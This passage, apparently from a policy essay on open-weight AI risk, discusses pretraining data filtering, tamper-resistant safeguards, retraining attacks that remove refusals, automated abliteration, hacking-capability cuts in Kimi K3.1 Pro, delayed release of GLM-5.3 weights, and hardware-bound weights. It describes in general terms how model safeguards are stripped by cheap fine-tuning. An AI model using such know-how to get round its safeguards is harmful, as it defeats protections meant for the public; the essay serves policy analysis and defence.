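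The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by retraining them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. After 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly, the models still substantially resisted learning it, whereas defences added after training usually fail within several hundred steps. Retraining on harmless text didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly disabled the defences added after training. This matters to companies that adapt models for their own products, because they could weaken a safeguard by accident.

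O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many. Their retraining took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone equipped to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a review that Casper led, estimates that such an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Attackers may find suitable data harder to get than computing power. The dataset and test questions that O'Brien and colleagues used had cost their creators more than $200,000, and they covered only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. An attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble a dataset of the dangerous knowledge itself. If so, filtering would turn a ten-minute job into a project for specialists, and a law would have a better chance of deterring them. But the obstacle would disappear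 if someone published a good dataset. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues did not release the documents they had filtered out.

### What filtering leaves in

A filtered model can still use information supplied with a question, for example by a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, another defence, which disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen subjects, made such answers less likely, but no combination of defences worked in every test.

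This weakness may matter less than it seems, because a person who can find the right passage could read it without the model's help. But the model might understand a passage that its user doesn't. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, nobody has yet compared how well large models with and without expert knowledge use search tools on complex real tasks. Human experts search their own subjects better than novices do, so a model without expert knowledge might also search poorly, which would hinder an attacker.

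Filtering training data also removes knowledge much better than bad behaviour. A model doesn't need rare facts to write abuse or agree to help with a crime, and filtering out toxic text has not reliably made models safer. A copy of a filtered model with its safeguards removed would still write a scam email. Filtering is therefore a poor defence against fraud and harassment, but it is promising against the rare attacks for which the main obstacle is a lack of expert knowledge.

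Takedowns are least effective against those attacks. In the earlier example, a measure that deterred most casual users but few determined ones cut the annual chance of a catastrophe only from 1.00% to 0.95%. If filtering halved each determined user's chance of causing one, the annual risk would fall to 0.50%, a reduction ten times as large. Nobody knows whether filtering would reduce the risk that much for a real model.

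The models in *Deep Ignorance* were much smaller and less capable than the best open-weight models, and the main tests were multiple-choice questions. Later work suggests that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was less effective, giving results equivalent to training an unfiltered model with about a thirtieth of the computing power. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one, which eases the worry that a model must know a subject to recognise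 a dangerous request.

The Casper review cites contrary evidence from a study that found filtering ineffective in a commercial model, OpenAI's gpt-oss. The reason is hard to establish because developers often don't report how much data they removed or how much computing power they used for filtering.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking skills

Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology, because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills, and both build on ordinary programming, which customers want. Moonshot tried to separate hacking from ordinary programming in Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company had removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and practice tasks, while keeping general coding skills.

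Moonshot measured the result with an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, parallel version without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

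The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3, the model it replaced, so the released model was still far better at hacking.

One likely reason is that a model that gets better at programming also gets better at hacking. Another is that Moonshot AI started filtering late. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so filtering the new training material would not have removed the knowledge already in Kimi K3. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered the material from the start of training.

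Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own test it succeeded, since the released model scored below DeepSeek's and the version without the cuts would have scored higher than DeepSeek's. But the effect of one developer's restraint depends on its rivals, because anyone who wanted a stronger open-weight model for hacking could use DeepSeek's. The released model's scores also don't show how quickly retraining could restore the missing skills.

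Chinese developers may soon have a legal reason to filter as well. AsiaOne reported that China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. The effect on open-weight models will depend on the final rules.

For dangerous skills that defenders need, another option might be to confine the skill to a separate part of the model during training, then leave that part out of the published file. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the consultancy Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, researchers have demonstrated this only on a small scale.

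### Training safeguards to resist alteration

Developers could leave more useful knowledge in a model if they could make its refusals harder to remove. In August 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a method called TAR, which simulates tampering during training so that the model's safeguards will withstand real tampering. Researchers often reported that such defences withstood hostile retraining on thousands or even tens of thousands of examples.

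Those claims have not held up well. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that the best resistance outside testers have found lasts only several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate, and because earlier evaluations had found that its resistance was short-lived and that it damaged the model's general abilities.

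Part of the confusion came from researchers testing their defences in different ways. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences such as TAR, against the same nine kinds of tampering. It counted tampering as successful only if the model kept most of its general ability, since a model that agrees to everything but can no longer reason poses little threat. Every model was vulnerable to at least one kind of tampering. The models had at most about 8 billion parameters, and models of that size are also the ones people most often strip of safeguards.

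Attackers can keep trying new methods on a published model for years, and only one has to work. Methods that require skill also tend to become automated, as abliteration did once Heretic appeared. A defence that takes a specialist a month to defeat would be a great improvement, but defeating it might become easier over time.

Developers also have a commercial reason not to make their models too resistant to retraining. Many customers choose open weights because they can retrain the model for their own language, products or records. A defence that blocked all retraining would drive these customers away, so developers need one that blocks only harmful changes.

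Few developers seem to be trying to make their models resist tampering. The Casper review examined what developers had published about ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. For six of the families, developers reported at least some filtering or other selection of data for safety. None mentioned training a model to resist tampering, and only OpenAI reported testing what tampering could do to its model. Among image and video generators that people commonly use for deepfakes, only the developers of FLUX and Wan2.x reported selecting data for safety. Some companies may have done more than they published. The review notes that private companies have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open-weight models. A law could create an incentive by requiring developers to test altered copies before release, but it could not require a level of resistance that nobody yet knows how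 to achieve.

### Holding the weights back

A developer can also offer a model through its own service first and publish the weights later. None of the ten developers in the review had reported doing this for safety. In August 2026 Z.ai, one of the ten, did so with GLM-5.3.

Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but withheld the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that it scored 54.4 on one test of exploiting such flaws, up from 24.4 for its predecessor. Vetted security partners examined the model first, and other customers then got access through Z.ai's service. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly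 given safety as the reason for delaying a model's weights.

Z.ai also said that it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work. The screening and monitoring protect only Z.ai's own service. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model was released "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse". They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and does not publish its own models' weights.

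Two weeks is a short time to repair the world's software, but a longer delay can help considerably. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 the first open-weight model with similar abilities, so by their account the defenders had a head start of four or five months. Some of the vulnerabilities may still have been open to attack when the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, because after a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix and every user has to install it.

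The head start is also shrinking. The gap between closed and open-weight models in AISI's hacking tests narrowed in 2026, though Import AI (2026), a newsletter, notes that it is somewhat longer for attacks that take many steps. A developer gains nothing by withholding its weights once someone else publishes an equally capable model.

Withholding the abilities that each new generation of closed models adds can give defenders a head start, as it did with Mythos Preview, even if it lasts only a few months. Some people think it is already too late to withhold anything. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, no longer believe that anyone can confine AI's hacking abilities to well-meaning users, and it agrees with them. This is convincing for abilities that open-weight models already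 have, but not for the new ones.

A delay also allows outsiders to test a model while the developer can still decide to withhold the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American governments' testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, used the interval to assess its hacking ability and published their findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Eleven days leaves little time to act on bad results, and neither institute could order Moonshot to wait. The American bills that would let a regulator block dangerous models would give such tests more force, at least for developers subject to American law.

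### Locks that a developer can renew

DRM companies often delayed circumvention by updating their protections, as satellite broadcasters did by constantly changing their keys. The body that licensed AACS could revoke a compromised player's keys so that the player would not play discs made later. Online games check a user's software or account whenever it connects to the company's server.

All these measures work because customers keep needing something from the company, such as the next broadcast, a new disc or a live game. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model needs nothing more from its developer. The model runs without a key or an internet connection, so the developer has nothing to revoke and no opportunity to check.

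| DRM measure | Readable weights on a user's machine | Encrypted or hardware-bound weights |
|---|---|---|
| Changing or revoking keys | Not possible, because the model needs no key | Possible, if the machine needs fresh permission to run the model |
| Online checks | Not possible, because the model works offline | Possible, if the model must contact a server before it starts |
| A stronger lock on the next product | Possible, but old models stay as they are | Possible, and the developer could also stop approving old models |

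A hardware-bound model would come as an encrypted file that runs only on approved machines. A secure component in each machine would confirm that the machine was approved, then unlock the weights without letting the owner read them. Anti-circumvention law would probably protect this encryption better than it protects a model's refusals. But if one readable copy got out, people could use it without breaking the encryption, as they can with an unscrambled copy of a film.

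The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls encryption and hardware methods promising but says that nobody has demonstrated them on the largest models. They would also require specialised, secure machines, which smaller organisations might not be able to afford.

Another option is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The Casper review reports that existing systems can only handle models with tens of millions of parameters. Even a model small enough to run on a laptop, with 8 billion parameters, is at least 80 times too large.

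A developer could keep part of the model on its own server and publish the rest. The two parts would have to exchange data for every piece of text the model produces, which would slow the model down. Researchers also don't know how large the unpublished part would have to be to stay secret.

All these designs would remove much of what people value in open weights. Outside researchers could no longer study the weights directly to find flaws or learn how the model works. Customers could adapt the model only in ways the developer allowed. A developer that checked every machine would know who was using the model and could cut off a critic, a competitor or a whole country. If the company closed its servers, the model might stop working. In July 2026, Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on its systems because it did not need Z.ai's permission to start the model or use it on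 attack code.

A hardware-bound copy could give users more access to a model that the developer would otherwise keep entirely on its own servers. A hospital could run the copy without sending patients' records to the developer, which it cannot do with an ordinary closed model. This could be a way to widen access to a dangerous model without publishing readable weights. If a model is safe enough to publish, however, binding it to hardware would mostly take freedom away from users.
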